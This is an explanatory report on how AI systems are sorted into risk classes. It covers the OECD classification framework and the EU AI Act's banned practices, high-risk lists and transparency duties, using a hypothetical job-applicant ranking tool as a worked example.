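# Classifying AI systems by risk level and by their impact on people, society and the environment

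## Purpose and basic terms of AI risk classification

AI risk classification sorts artificial intelligence systems into categories according to the harm they could do. Governments use it mainly to decide which systems to ban, which to regulate closely and which to leave alone. An AI system is software that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This definition follows Article 3 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, and covers systems ranging from a program that suggests the next word in a text message to one that recommends who should get a kidney. A risk class is a category that carries a ban, a set of duties or no duties.

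### Why regulators sort AI systems

Complying with AI rules takes money and attention. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), EU law requires a company to put a high-risk system through a conformity assessment (a check against the legal requirements), set up human oversight and keep extensive technical documents before it can sell the system. Regulators also need staff who can check this work. Yet the European Commission's *AI Act* overview puts most AI systems at limited or no risk. If that is right, strict rules for every system would direct most of the spending to systems that pose little or no risk, while light rules for every system would give too little protection from the few that might cause harm.

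Regulating an AI system places a burden on its provider, its deployer and regulators. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name; the deployer is the organisation that uses it in its own work. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, weigh this burden against the reduction in risk that a rule achieves. Lawmakers can avoid a risk by banning the system, reduce it by imposing duties, or accept it where the burden of regulation would outweigh its benefits. On this view, they should consider the benefits of the system's purpose and then choose the least burdensome class that still reduces the remaining risk to an acceptable level. This approach reflects proportionality, a general principle of EU law that requires measures to be suitable, necessary and balanced, as *The science and practice of proportionality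 in AI risk evaluations* (2026) explains.

*Bounding the Black Box* states that no major framework defines acceptable risk in measurable terms. Most jurisdictions agree that duties should match harm, but this principle therefore leaves open how much harm justifies how much duty. The principle also gives providers a reason to argue for a lower risk class. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which a company chooses a method of measuring risk that puts its own system in a lower category.

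### Hazard, harm and risk

A hazard is anything with the potential to cause harm. In *Why a tiger is a hazard, but not necessarily a risk*, Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) gives the example of a tiger, which can badly injure people whether it lives in a zoo or in the wild. Exposure is contact with the hazard. Bitter apricot kernels release hydrogen cyanide when chewed, so a person's exposure depends on how many they eat. Harm is the damage itself, such as a child's burn from a hot stove.

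Severity is how bad the harm is; a broken hip from a fall is more severe than a bruise. Likelihood is how probable the harm is. Reversibility is how far people can get back to where they were before the harm; an overcharge that a shop can refund is more reversible than the loss of a family photograph in a fire.

Risk brings likelihood and severity together. Lightning is a hazard and standing under a tree in a thunderstorm is a risk, in the example from EFSA's *Hazard vs. Risk*, a page by the European Food Safety Authority. (EFSA defines risk there by likelihood alone. The AI Act and the BfR both add severity, and that is the sense to keep in mind for AI.)

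Official bodies define some of these terms differently. In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, Perset and Aranda (2024) set out definitions for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. They define an "AI incident" as an event that leads to harm and an "AI hazard" as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, which includes near misses. A hazard in this sense is an event such as leaving a tiger's cage unlocked, rather than the tiger itself. They count as harm any injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of human rights or of certain legal protections, and damage to property, communities or the environment.

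The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), guidance from a human rights organisation separate from the EU, defines severity by scale (how serious the harm is), scope (how many people it reaches and for how long) and reversibility. Perset and Aranda list reversibility as a separate dimension, so a "high severity" rating may not mean the same thing in two schemes. HUDERIA also uses "exposure" to mean the share of a group that a system harms. For example, poor people may have high exposure to a model that allocates public benefits.

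Likelihood depends on what counts as the event. If a system wrongs a person in one interaction out of a thousand, the likelihood per interaction is 0.1 percent. Over 5,000 independent interactions, the chance that it wrongs at least one person is 1 − 0.999^5000, or more than 99 percent. Both figures are correct, and a provider who wants a low risk class will quote the lower one. Gasiola and colleagues add that a provider who estimates likelihood only from recorded harms has a reason to record little, since an unobserved harm gets a probability of zero.

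Severity is even harder to quantify when the harm is to a person's rights rather than to their health or finances. Courts sometimes assign a monetary value to such harm. In *Bindl v Commission*, an EU court ordered the European Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred. No comparable figure exists for harm to free expression or the rule of law. Gasiola and colleagues propose ranking such harms from least to most severe, without a common unit.

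Then comes the step of combining the two. The standard formula is expected risk, which multiplies the probability of each outcome by its severity and adds up the results:

Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

Here E stands for an outcome, P(E) for its probability and s(E) for its severity. With a 30 percent chance of a harm rated 1,000 and a 70 percent chance of no harm, expected risk is 0.3 × 1,000 + 0.7 × 0 = 300. Under this formula, a rare disaster can score lower than a likely but minor harm. Suppose system A has a 0.1 percent chance of a harm rated 1,000, and system B has a 50 percent chance of a harm rated 5. Their expected risks are 1 and 2.5, so a regulator with a cut-off at 2 would regulate B but not A. A regulator who looks at severity first, and estimates likelihood only for systems above a severity of, say, 100, would regulate A but not B. Gasiola and colleagues read the EU AI Act as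 closer to this severity-first approach, since it bans some practices regardless of how probable the harm is.

### Models, systems and uses

A regulator also has to decide what it is classifying. For today's neural networks, *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as the trained parameters and their architecture. A system is the model plus other components, including an interface that takes in inputs and delivers outputs. A use is what someone does with the system in a particular place and for a particular purpose.

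A rule that classifies AI systems, rather than the models inside them, can treat two uses of the same model differently. For example, one company might build a language model, which is trained to read and write text, into a word processor to correct spelling. Another might build the same model into a program that reads benefits claims and recommends whether to pay them. An error in the word processor leaves a typo in a letter, while an error in the benefits program can leave a family without rent money. A rule that classified the model would have to treat both products alike, so it would impose either too many requirements on the spelling checker or too few on the benefits program.

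Classifying AI by system fails when a benefits office buys a general chatbot, because officials can use the same model and system for different tasks. An official might ask it to correct a letter, then ask it whether a claimant qualifies for benefits. The OECD makes the same point with face recognition, which works well for unlocking a phone but can infringe human rights in other uses.

The EU AI Act classifies AI systems partly by their intended purpose, which Article 3 defines as the use the provider has in mind, as shown in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. The provider of a general chatbot may have no particular use in mind. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues that the user then defines the intended purpose, and may take on the provider's legal duties if the use is high-risk. These duties could be a heavy burden for an office that bought the chatbot as a writing aid.

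Some rules also classify AI models. A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and companies can build it into many systems. If the model has a dangerous ability or flaw, every product that contains it may have the same problem. Checking the model once can be cheaper than checking each product, and some harms, such as help with making a weapon, do not depend on the provider's intended use for the model.

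Disputes already depend on where the model ends and the system begins. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of the chat application AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model because components they had added elicited the obscene output. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over the personal data behind its model, then let the service return after OpenAI added disclosures. This remedy applied to the system, but the data may have remained embedded in the model. Written definitions are of limited help. Sun and colleagues collected 83 for "AI system" and related terms but only 43 for "AI model" and related terms, many of which define a model only by its place in a system.

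### Classification and impact assessment

A classification assigns a system to a category by applying a rule to a few facts, such as what the system is for, so two people with the same facts should reach the same answer. An impact assessment examines in a structured way what one system may do to people, society or the environment in one setting, and produces findings about that case.

HUDERIA describes what an impact assessment can involve. A team describes the system and its context, identifies who might be harmed and how, and judges the scale, scope, reversibility and probability of each harm. It may consult the people affected. It then plans how to prevent or repair the harm, and it can conclude that the system should not be built, for instance because existing methods would solve the problem better. Most rules would put the same scheduling program in the same class at two hospitals, but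 an assessment could find a serious problem at one of them if half its patients cannot read the language of the reminders.

A rule is quick to apply, and a provider can use it before spending much, but it will misclassify unusual cases. An assessment can catch these, but it takes weeks of work and depends more on the assessor's judgement. Many schemes therefore combine the two. HUDERIA begins with a triage step so that low-risk systems can skip the full process, and a system's legal class can require its deployer to carry out an assessment.

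Schemes also differ in whether a system's class has legal consequences. The OECD's descriptive framework for classifying AI systems gives officials a common vocabulary for inventories and policy debates, but imposes no duties. HUDERIA is guidance that governments may adopt, adapt or ignore. Under the EU AI Act, by contrast, the class determines whether a provider may sell a system and what it must do beforehand. Errors in a descriptive inventory can distort statistics, while errors in a legal class can leave people without protection or give a small company unnecessary work. Companies also have a reason to contest a legal class.

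### A tool that ranks job applicants

One hypothetical case is enough to compare very different rules. It adapts an example from the European Commission's draft guidance on recruitment software.

| Feature | The applicant-ranking tool |
|---|---|
| Provider | A software company, which built the tool on another developer's general-purpose language model |
| Deployer | A public agency that receives about 5,000 applications a year for office jobs |
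| Inputs | CVs; answers about education, work history and skills; the job description; the agency's records of past hiring. No video, voice or social media data |
| Outputs | A score from 0 to 100 for each applicant, a ranked list and a suggested shortlist |
| Users | Recruitment staff, and a hiring official who makes the final choice |
| Affected people | All applicants; less directly, the agency's employees and the public it serves |

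The official can open any application and choose someone with a low score, but sees the ranking before the files. When a post has hundreds of applicants, many applications near the bottom of the ranking will never be read by a human.

The main hazard is in the hiring records. If the agency used to favour men or pass over people with disabilities, the tool may learn to do the same. The harm is the loss of a fair chance at a job, and perhaps of its income. The agency can reverse this fairly easily while the post is open, but hardly at all once someone else has started work. Likelihood is harder to judge. The Commission's overview notes that people often cannot find out why an AI system produced a given result, which makes unfair treatment in hiring hard to detect.

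Regulators and standards bodies have five main kinds of rule for turning facts like these into a class:

- lists of uses, which ask whether the intended purpose appears on a list;
- tests of the decision affected, which ask what the output helps to decide and how much it counts;
- scored questionnaires, which add up points for the answers and convert the total into a level;
- ratings of severity and likelihood, which an assessor makes for each case;
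- thresholds of compute or capability, which apply to general-purpose models and measure the arithmetic that went into training or what the model can do.

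## Describing a system by its characteristics: the OECD framework

All five kinds of rule depend on facts about a system, and someone has to decide which facts to record. In February 2022, the OECD published a list of such facts, the Framework for the Classification of AI Systems. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) count 37 criteria in the framework, grouped into five dimensions: People and Planet, Economic Context, Data and Input, AI Model, and Task and Output. Most criteria are questions with a short list of possible answers.

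For most criteria, the 2022 report explains why the answer matters, usually by naming one or more of the OECD AI Principles, ten principles that governments adopted in 2019. Five are values for the people who build and run AI systems: benefit to people and the planet; human rights, privacy and fairness; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. The other five are recommendations to governments on research, data and computing power, regulation, jobs and international cooperation. An official can use these links to see which policy concern an answer bears on, but not how serious the concern is.

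A developer can describe the data, model and task "in the lab", before anyone uses the system. The People and Planet and Economic Context criteria mostly require knowing the particular use "in the field". After a trial in 2021, the OECD labelled 13 of the 37 criteria, 11 of them technical, as ones to answer only where objective and consistent information is available.

### People and Planet

This dimension begins with the competence of users, who may be amateurs with no training, practitioners trained on the system, or AI experts. The OECD links competence to accountability, transparency and safety, presumably because an untrained user is less likely to notice a wrong output. It then lists the people and bodies that the system affects, whether or not they use it: workers, consumers, businesses, government agencies, researchers, and children or other vulnerable groups. Consumer, labour or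 child protection law may already cover some of them.

"Optionality" is the degree of choice people have about whether the system affects them. An assessor can answer that users cannot opt out, can opt out, can challenge or correct the output, or can reverse it afterwards. The definition covers affected people as well as users, but the answers mention only users. A bank clerk, for example, may be free to ignore a credit score that the borrower cannot opt out of. An assessor would therefore do better to answer for each group separately.

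The framework has one checklist for human rights and another for well-being. The rights list includes liberty, freedom of expression, equality, social and economic rights and the quality of democratic institutions. The well-being list includes health, housing, income, job quality and social connections. It also includes the quality of the environment, as a single line with no unit of measurement. The assessor marks each item "outcome-dependent" or "no impact", so a mild effect on health and a fatal one get the same mark. The OECD treats transparency and accountability as more important where a system's outputs can affect rights. It names job screening, criminal sentencing and decisions about education as high-stakes uses that often call for formal safeguards such as appeals, and treats restaurant recommendations as low-risk.

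The last criterion is the potential to displace human work, which relates to the principle about jobs. The OECD rates this potential as high for tasks with clearly defined processes and outputs, low for tasks that need social skills or reasoning about new situations, and absent where people could not do the task as accurately or at the same scale, as in some cyberattack detection.

### Economic Context

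The framework records a system's sector using the International Standard Industrial Classification, whose 21 sections run from agriculture to international bodies. The framework does not cover military uses. It also records the business function, such as logistics, accounting or human resource management. For a tool that any sector might use, the function can matter more than the sector. The OECD's example is a forecasting algorithm, which may have different policy implications when it improves logistics than when it supports hiring decisions. The framework also includes the business model (for-profit, non-profit or public service), which helps to show what the operator wants the system to achieve. For example, the operator of a service funded by advertising may want to hold people's attention.

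A system counts as critical if an interruption would seriously harm health, safety, essential services or the economy. A system used in a critical sector is not necessarily critical itself; software that tracks staff hours in a hospital, for example, is not. The OECD ties this criterion to security and safety, and notes that some critical sectors already face checks before anything goes wrong.

Breadth of deployment has four values: pilot, narrow (one company or a small region), broad (for example, one sector across several countries) and widespread (across countries and sectors). A benefits system that covers one whole country falls between narrow and broad. Perset and colleagues later designed a form for incident reports that fixes this by listing a country under "broad". The OECD framework rates technical maturity on a nine-step scale adapted from NASA, from 1 (researchers have reported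 the basic principles) to 9 (the finished system works in real operation).

### Data and Input

The origin of the data matters for privacy because people are more aware of some kinds of collection than others. People knowingly hand over "provided" data, for example in a licence application. "Observed" data come from watching behaviour, for example through a website's logs. "Derived" data, such as credit scores, are produced from other data. The other two categories are expert input, which is human knowledge written down as rules, and synthetic data, which usually come from simulations.

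Other criteria cover whether humans or sensors collected the data, whether the data change over time, and whether they are proprietary, public or personal. Personal data fall into five states of identifiability, from data that name a person to statistics about a group. The dimension also covers structure, format, size and quality. Quality affects fairness most directly, because it concerns whether the data are fit for the purpose and represent the people concerned. The OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI* mentions a large technology company that scrapped an AI hiring tool because it discriminated against women, a problem that the size or format of a dataset would not reveal.

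### AI Model

The 11 criteria here describe how the system works internally. A model may be symbolic (it follows rules that people wrote), statistical (it finds patterns in data) or a hybrid of the two. The type of model affects explainability, since a person can often read the rules of a symbolic model, but the mathematical relationships in a neural network may be impossible to follow. The criteria also cover whether developers built the model from rules, from labelled or unlabelled examples, by trial and error, or by a mixture of these, and whether it keeps changing in use. A model that does may start to behave in ways that nobody foresaw.

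One criterion helps to settle who is responsible for what. A developer may offer everyone the same "universal" model, a "customisable" model that others can retrain, or a "tailored" model trained on one client's data. The OECD puts most of the work of managing risk on the developer of a universal or tailored model, but expects much of it to shift to whoever retrains a customisable one. The rest of the dimension covers:

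- how much information about the model is available, and under what licence;
- whether the model generates new material or only sorts and predicts;
- whether the system contains one model or several;
- whether training happens in one place or across many devices;
- whether outputs involve chance, which makes a result harder to reproduce;
- whether people can understand and challenge the outputs.

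### Task and Output

The framework lists seven tasks: recognition, event detection, forecasting, personalisation, interaction support (as in chatbots), goal-driven optimisation, and reasoning with knowledge structures. Each raises its own concerns. Forecasting, for example, may need a person in the loop for accountability, and a chatbot may need to disclose that it is a chatbot. Further criteria cover combinations of tasks, the area of application (such as language or robotics), and whether there is a standard method for evaluating the output.

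Autonomy has four levels, which depend on what a person must do before the system acts:

- no-action autonomy: the system only recommends, and a person uses or ignores the recommendation;
- low: the system acts if a person agrees;
- medium: the system acts unless a person vetoes the action;
- high: the system acts without human involvement.

The OECD considers high autonomy most important where a system serves a critical function or could put human rights at risk.

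### Three profiles compared

The 2022 report applies the framework to a credit-scoring system, a factory management system, OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that plays the board game Go. The table compares two of these systems with the applicant-ranking tool. The answers for the tool are based on the facts of the hypothetical case.

| Criterion | Credit-scoring system | AlphaGo Zero | Applicant-ranking tool |
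|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Amateurs (bank employees) | Experts (DeepMind's engineers) | Recruitment staff: practitioners if the agency trains them, otherwise amateurs |
| Who is affected | Consumers, the bank | Nobody for now | Applicants, the agency |
| Optionality | Cannot opt out | Some, if anyone deploys it | The official can ignore the score; applicants cannot avoid it |
| Rights at stake | Rule of law, equality, property, economic and social rights | None | Equality, economic and social rights |
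| Well-being at stake | Seven areas, including health and education | None | Income, job quality, mental health |
| Displacement potential | Depends on the setting | Low | Probably high for the sifting of applications |
| Sector and function | Finance; sales and customer service | Arts and recreation; no function | Public administration; human resources |
| Business model | For profit | Non-profit or for profit | Public service |
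| Critical function | Yes | No | No |
| Breadth | Broad | Narrow | Narrow |
| Maturity | 9 | 8 | 9 once in regular use |
| Origin of data | Experts, loan candidates, observation, derived scores | Rules of Go, observation, synthetic data | Applicants; the agency's hiring records |
| Rights in data | Personal and proprietary | Public and proprietary | Personal and proprietary |
| Data quality | Appropriate, quality unknown | Representative, little noise | Doubtful if past hiring was biased |
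| Model type | Hybrid | Hybrid | Statistical |
| Changes in use | Yes | Yes | Unknown until the provider says |
| Development | Depends on the setting | Depends on the setting | Customisable |
| Task | Forecasting, reasoning | Forecasting, optimisation, reasoning | Forecasting |
| Autonomy | Low | High | None |

Autonomy alone is a poor guide to risk. AlphaGo Zero is the most autonomous system, but the least is at stake in its use, and credit scoring can affect four groups of rights despite having little autonomy. The OECD's answers are also open to dispute. Its credit-scoring profile lists civic engagement and environmental quality among the areas of well-being at stake but omits housing and income, which a refused loan affects most directly.

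The applicant-ranking tool fits some of the menus badly. Applicants are not quite workers or consumers. The OECD gives recruitment systems as an example of reasoning with knowledge structures, yet a tool that learns from past hiring is closer to forecasting, which includes selecting the best fit. The autonomy answer is the most misleading, because the criterion is based on the formal arrangement rather than on how busy staff work. The official may disregard the ranking, which meets the definition of no-action autonomy, but if nobody opens the files at the bottom, the ranking has in practice rejected those applicants. The agency would also struggle to describe the training data for the general-purpose model inside the tool, because another company trained it.

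### From a profile to a class

None of these answers makes the tool high-risk or low-risk. The framework does not weight its criteria, and some answers, such as the sector, have no natural order from safe to dangerous. It does not cover how likely a harm is. It also leaves out safeguards, so two agencies with the same tool would have the same profile even if only one checked the rankings for bias.

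To assign an AI system to a risk class, a regulator must choose which criteria count, decide which answers indicate higher risk, combine those answers, set a cut-off and attach duties to the result. As a starting point, the OECD lists three criteria that risk schemes typically use: the severity and probability of harm, the number of people affected, and optionality, meaning how much choice people have over whether the system affects them. It doesn't specify how to combine the criteria, and it warns that they may depend on one another.

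The choice of rule can reverse the result, even when the profiles are the same. Suppose a "rights rule" makes a system high-risk if it can affect human rights and the people affected cannot opt out. Credit scoring and the applicant-ranking tool are then high-risk, and AlphaGo Zero is not. Now suppose a "points rule" gives 0 to 3 points for autonomy, 0 to 3 for breadth and 3 for a critical function. Credit scoring gets 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, AlphaGo Zero 3 + 1 + 0 = 4, and the applicant-ranking tool 0 + 1 + 0 = 1. With a cut-off at 3, the regulator would supervise AlphaGo Zero, which plays a board game, but not the applicant-ranking tool, which can keep people from getting a job. The OECD considers every criterion in the points rule relevant to policy.

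There is still a case for only describing systems. A government that uses the framework shares a vocabulary with others, and if it changes its rule for classifying systems, it can sort the same profiles again without collecting the facts again. Specialist bodies can adapt the criteria to their field. In the United Kingdom, the medicines regulator and the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises on treatments, have used the framework to help decide which health technologies to assess. Providers also have less reason to slant their answers, because no duty follows from them.

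But the lack of consequences also gives providers little reason to answer carefully, and a profile alone does not protect anyone. In its 2022 report, the OECD also argued for grouping applications into a small number of risk levels, and planned a method for doing so that would draw on evidence from real incidents. A profile seems most useful as an entry in a public register or as the first stage of a legal test. A regulator who already knows which test to apply probably needs far fewer than 37 answers.

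### General-purpose models and agents

The OECD framework was already difficult to apply to general-purpose models in 2022. Its profile of GPT-3 lists the business function as "any", and completing the profile required assuming one use, creative writing. The report concludes that the framework suits specific applications better than generic systems.

The OECD framework has no single criterion for how general a system is. The OECD instead suggests combining the size of the dataset, the way the developer supplies the model and the mix of tasks, but it marked all three criteria as hard to answer reliably. No criterion covers training compute or dangerous capabilities. Writing text and making images, now among the most familiar uses of AI, are not among the framework's seven tasks and appear only as an example of a system that combines several of them.

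The OECD expected to review the framework regularly, but in August 2026 its website still presented the 2022 version. Changes have instead come through a common form on which anyone could report an AI incident. To design it, Perset and colleagues collected 88 possible criteria from the framework and three databases of incidents and product recalls, then cut them to 29. The form adds content generation to the list of tasks and includes a question about whether several AI systems interacted. It also has a severity scale from "hazard" to "disaster", which applies to events rather than systems.

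The form keeps all five of the framework's dimensions but has fewer criteria, especially in the technical dimensions. Data and Input falls from nine criteria to one, and AI Model from 11 to three. All seven mandatory questions concern the report itself or the harm, so a valid report can leave out every criterion in the original dimensions. The form also drops optionality, even though the OECD had named it as a typical test of risk. These choices may be sensible for a form that members of the public fill in after something has gone wrong, but they will make incident reports harder to compare with the profiles of systems in a register.

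AI agents are difficult to classify by autonomy alone. The OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026) examines how existing sources define AI agents and agentic AI. Agents pursue goals by acting on their environment, often with software tools, while agentic AI usually means several agents working together over long periods. According to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, the paper keeps the four levels of autonomy from 2022 but separates autonomy from agency, the capacity to form goals and plan towards them. A thermostat has high autonomy because it acts without human involvement, but it has no agency. The 2022 scale would put it on the same level as an agent that runs a company's advertising budget unsupervised. The paper suggests that future classifications might also record an agent's access to tools and its capacity to influence its environment.

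*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes five levels named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. This scale separates users who work alongside an agent from those who only approve its actions. The OECD's scale can miss this difference because it is based only on who makes the final decision. The definitions also remain unsettled. In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) compared eleven regulatory and industry frameworks, including the OECD's, with the designs of six leading developers, and found a persistent gap between the official definitions and the way developers build agents.

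Suppose the public agency replaced its ranking tool with an agent that searches the web for each applicant, books interviews and sends rejection emails. Parts of the 2022 framework would still work well. The origin of the data would change from "provided" to "provided and observed", which would alert an official to a new privacy problem. Autonomy would be harder to record, because the agent would have none over the final appointment and a great deal over the emails. Perset and colleagues' form records the maximum level, so it would at least capture the agent's autonomy over the emails. Neither the framework nor the form includes a question about which accounts and programs the agent can use, or how long it can work before a person checks its work.

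## Sorting by intended use: the European Union's tiers and lists

The EU AI Act classifies a system using far fewer facts than the 37 answers in the OECD framework, which can describe a system without putting it in a class. Outside regulated products such as lifts and medical devices, the most important fact is the system's intended purpose. If that purpose appears on a list in the Act, the system is normally high-risk.

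### From a German pyramid to the AI Act

Germany's Data Ethics Commission, a panel of experts that advised the federal government, proposed an early version of this design in 2019. It sorted algorithmic systems into a pyramid of five levels by how likely and how severe their harms were. Systems at the base would face no special rules. One level up, operators would have duties such as publishing a risk assessment. Systems with significant potential for harm might need approval before use, and those with serious potential for harm would also need constant supervision. The state would ban the systems at the top, in whole or in part.

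The European Commission's White Paper of February 2020 proposed only two classes. An application was high-risk if it belonged to a sector where serious risks were common, such as healthcare or transport, and the particular use was also likely to cause significant harm. Software for booking hospital appointments would normally meet the first condition but not the second. As an exception, recruitment software would have been high-risk in every sector. Providers of applications that were not high-risk could have applied for a voluntary label.

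The Commission returned to several tiers in its 2021 proposal. *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (Marcelin, 2026), written for the European Parliament's research service, lists them as unacceptable, high and limited risk. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, added a chapter on general-purpose AI models, and the final Act appeared in July 2024. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026) cites the Commission's phrase for the result, a "pyramid of criticality", which echoes the German proposal.

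The European Commission counts four tiers in the Act: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk. Gasiola and colleagues count three, because some legal scholars deny that limited risk, which brings only transparency duties, is a separate tier. Tiers should not overlap, but *Self-Service or Not?* (2026) notes, drawing on earlier research, that one system can be both high-risk and limited-risk. It seems more accurate to treat the transparency duties as an addition that can apply to any permitted system than as a separate tier.

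### The decision procedure

The Act can be read as a series of questions:

1. Is it an AI system? If not, the Act's rules for AI systems do not apply.
2. Does it involve a practice that Article 5 bans? If so, nobody may sell or use it for that practice.
3. Is it a safety component of a product under the safety laws in Annex I, or is it such a product itself? If so, and if the product needs a third-party conformity assessment, the system is high-risk under Article 6(1).
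4. Does its intended purpose include a use on the list in Annex III? If so, it is high-risk under Article 6(2), unless the provider can rely on the Article 6(3) filter, an exemption for systems that pose no significant risk.
5. Does it do anything that triggers the transparency duties in Article 50? These apply to high-risk systems too.

If a system meets only the first of these tests, the Act imposes no duties specific to its class. Gasiola and colleagues describe this as a residual category, for which the Act merely encourages voluntary codes of conduct. Providers and deployers of all AI systems must still take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, and other laws, such as data protection law, continue to apply.

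The provider answers the questions itself, and national authorities supervise the answers. To help both, the European Commission published a long draft interpretation in May 2026, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The Act's definition of an AI system already excludes some software that can do serious harm. Suppose an agency ranks job applicants with a formula its staff wrote by hand, giving ten points for a degree and five for each year of experience. The formula probably falls outside the Act because it does not infer anything. But an applicant at the bottom of its list loses the same chance of a job as one ranked last by an AI system.

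### Banned practices

Article 5 bans nine practices, according to the European Commission:

- harmful manipulation and deception;
- harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities;
- social scoring;
- predicting whether an individual will commit a crime;
- untargeted scraping of images to build face recognition databases;
- emotion recognition in workplaces and schools;
- using biometric data to deduce certain protected characteristics;
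- live remote biometric identification by police in public places;
- generating sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, a ban that lawmakers added in 2026.

Even for the banned uses, a provider cannot always tell from the list alone whether a system is covered. Gasiola and colleagues point out that the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities applies only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Someone therefore has to estimate how likely that harm is. Other bans have exceptions for particular purposes. For example, an employer may use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons, and the system is then high-risk instead of banned.

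### Safety components and the Digital Omnibus

Annex I lists laws that cover products such as toys, lifts, gas appliances, medical devices, cars and aircraft. An AI system in one of these products is high-risk only if it is a safety component (or the regulated product itself) and the relevant law requires a third-party conformity assessment, which is a check by an independent body. The Act therefore relies on older product laws to determine which products are dangerous.

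A component can count as a safety component because of its purpose or because of what happens when it fails. Software that detects a person near an industrial robot and stops the machine has a safety function. Software that makes a household gas boiler burn more efficiently does not, but the European Commission would still treat it as a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide or cause an explosion or fire. A program that only schedules the heating around a family's habits would not count, since the worst a fault could cause is a cold house or a higher bill. By the same reasoning, software that times the closing of lift doors would be a safety component, but software that recommends music in a toy would not.

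In July 2026 the European Union changed this part of the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). According to its preamble, the old definition of "safety component" was too unclear for providers to apply and risked making too many systems high-risk. Under the new wording, a component has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce dangers to people or property. A new Article 6(1a) excludes systems used solely for aspects of "user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation or convenience or quality control" that are unrelated to safety.

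This narrowing is smaller than it looks, because Article 6(1b) brings back any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. The boiler software is therefore still covered. In its draft of May 2026, the Commission had also interpreted the old definition in much the same way. The rules may have changed for property, however, because the exclusion in Article 6(1a) applies to optimisation software and the exception in Article 6(1b) mentions health and safety but not property. A system that optimises a machine's output and could wreck the machine, but not hurt anyone, now appears to be excluded. The definition still mentions property, so a court might disagree.

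Some products need an outside check only because of risks such as radio interference. Under Article 6(1c), that check no longer counts towards making the AI inside them high-risk if the interference does not affect health or safety.

The Omnibus also moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply directly to products in Section A. For products in Section B, the Act still determines the class, but most of the duties come from the product's own law. Manufacturers had complained about having to follow two overlapping sets of rules, and the Omnibus cites this overlap as a reason for the move. The software that stops the industrial robot remains high-risk, but most of the requirements for its provider will be in the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add rules on AI to that regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. Whether the move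 weakens protection depends on those rules, which must be consistent with the level of protection in the AI Act.

### The eight areas of Annex III

Annex III covers uses that mostly threaten people's rights and opportunities rather than their physical safety. It lists one or more uses in each of eight areas.

| Area | One listed use |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Recognising people's emotions, where the law allows it |
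| Critical infrastructure | Acting as a safety component in the supply of water |
| Education and vocational training | Evaluating what students have learned |
| Employment and management of workers | Monitoring and evaluating workers' performance |
| Essential private and public services | Assessing a person's creditworthiness |
| Law enforcement | Evaluating the reliability of evidence |
| Migration, asylum and border control | Helping officials to examine asylum applications |
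| Justice and democratic processes | Influencing the outcome of an election or referendum |

An AI system in one of the eight areas is covered by the list only if its specific use appears there. For example, a program that answers new employees' questions about company policy relates to employment, but its use is not listed. The European Commission treats the list of uses as exhaustive. It can add a use by a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, if the use falls within one of the eight areas and poses a risk at least as great as that of the uses already listed. Adding a ninth area would require a new law.

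Under the draft guidelines, a provider cannot avoid the high-risk class by excluding a use in its terms of service if its examples or marketing promote that use. If a provider presents a chatbot as suitable for almost any task and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of its intended purpose. This could make the provider responsible for a benefits office's use of the chatbot, whereas DLA Piper would place responsibility first on the office. A provider can avoid this problem by stating clear limits in all its materials, but buyers may ignore them.

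Adding a human reviewer does not change a system's class either, because human involvement affects how the system makes decisions, not the purpose for which the provider sells it. It can matter only as evidence under the Article 6(3) filter. Providers also cannot change the class by splitting a system into harmless-looking parts, because the draft guidelines treat parts that work together as one system. The same applies to AI agents that coordinate their actions.

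### Transparency duties

Article 50 concerns deception more than dangerous decisions. Providers must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and must mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and inform people exposed to emotion recognition. The duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, and the Commission issued guidelines two weeks earlier (Piñeiro, 2026, *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*). Providers of generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to begin marking their output.

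These duties can apply to trivial systems and to high-risk ones. A chatbot that recommends recipes has to disclose that it is a chatbot. A chatbot that interviews job applicants has to do the same and also meet the requirements for high-risk systems.

### When the high-risk duties begin

The high-risk rules for Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for Annex I a year later. The Omnibus moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Providers were short of technical standards explaining how to comply, and many countries had been slow to set up authorities. According to Marcelin, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard, on quality management, by October 2026.

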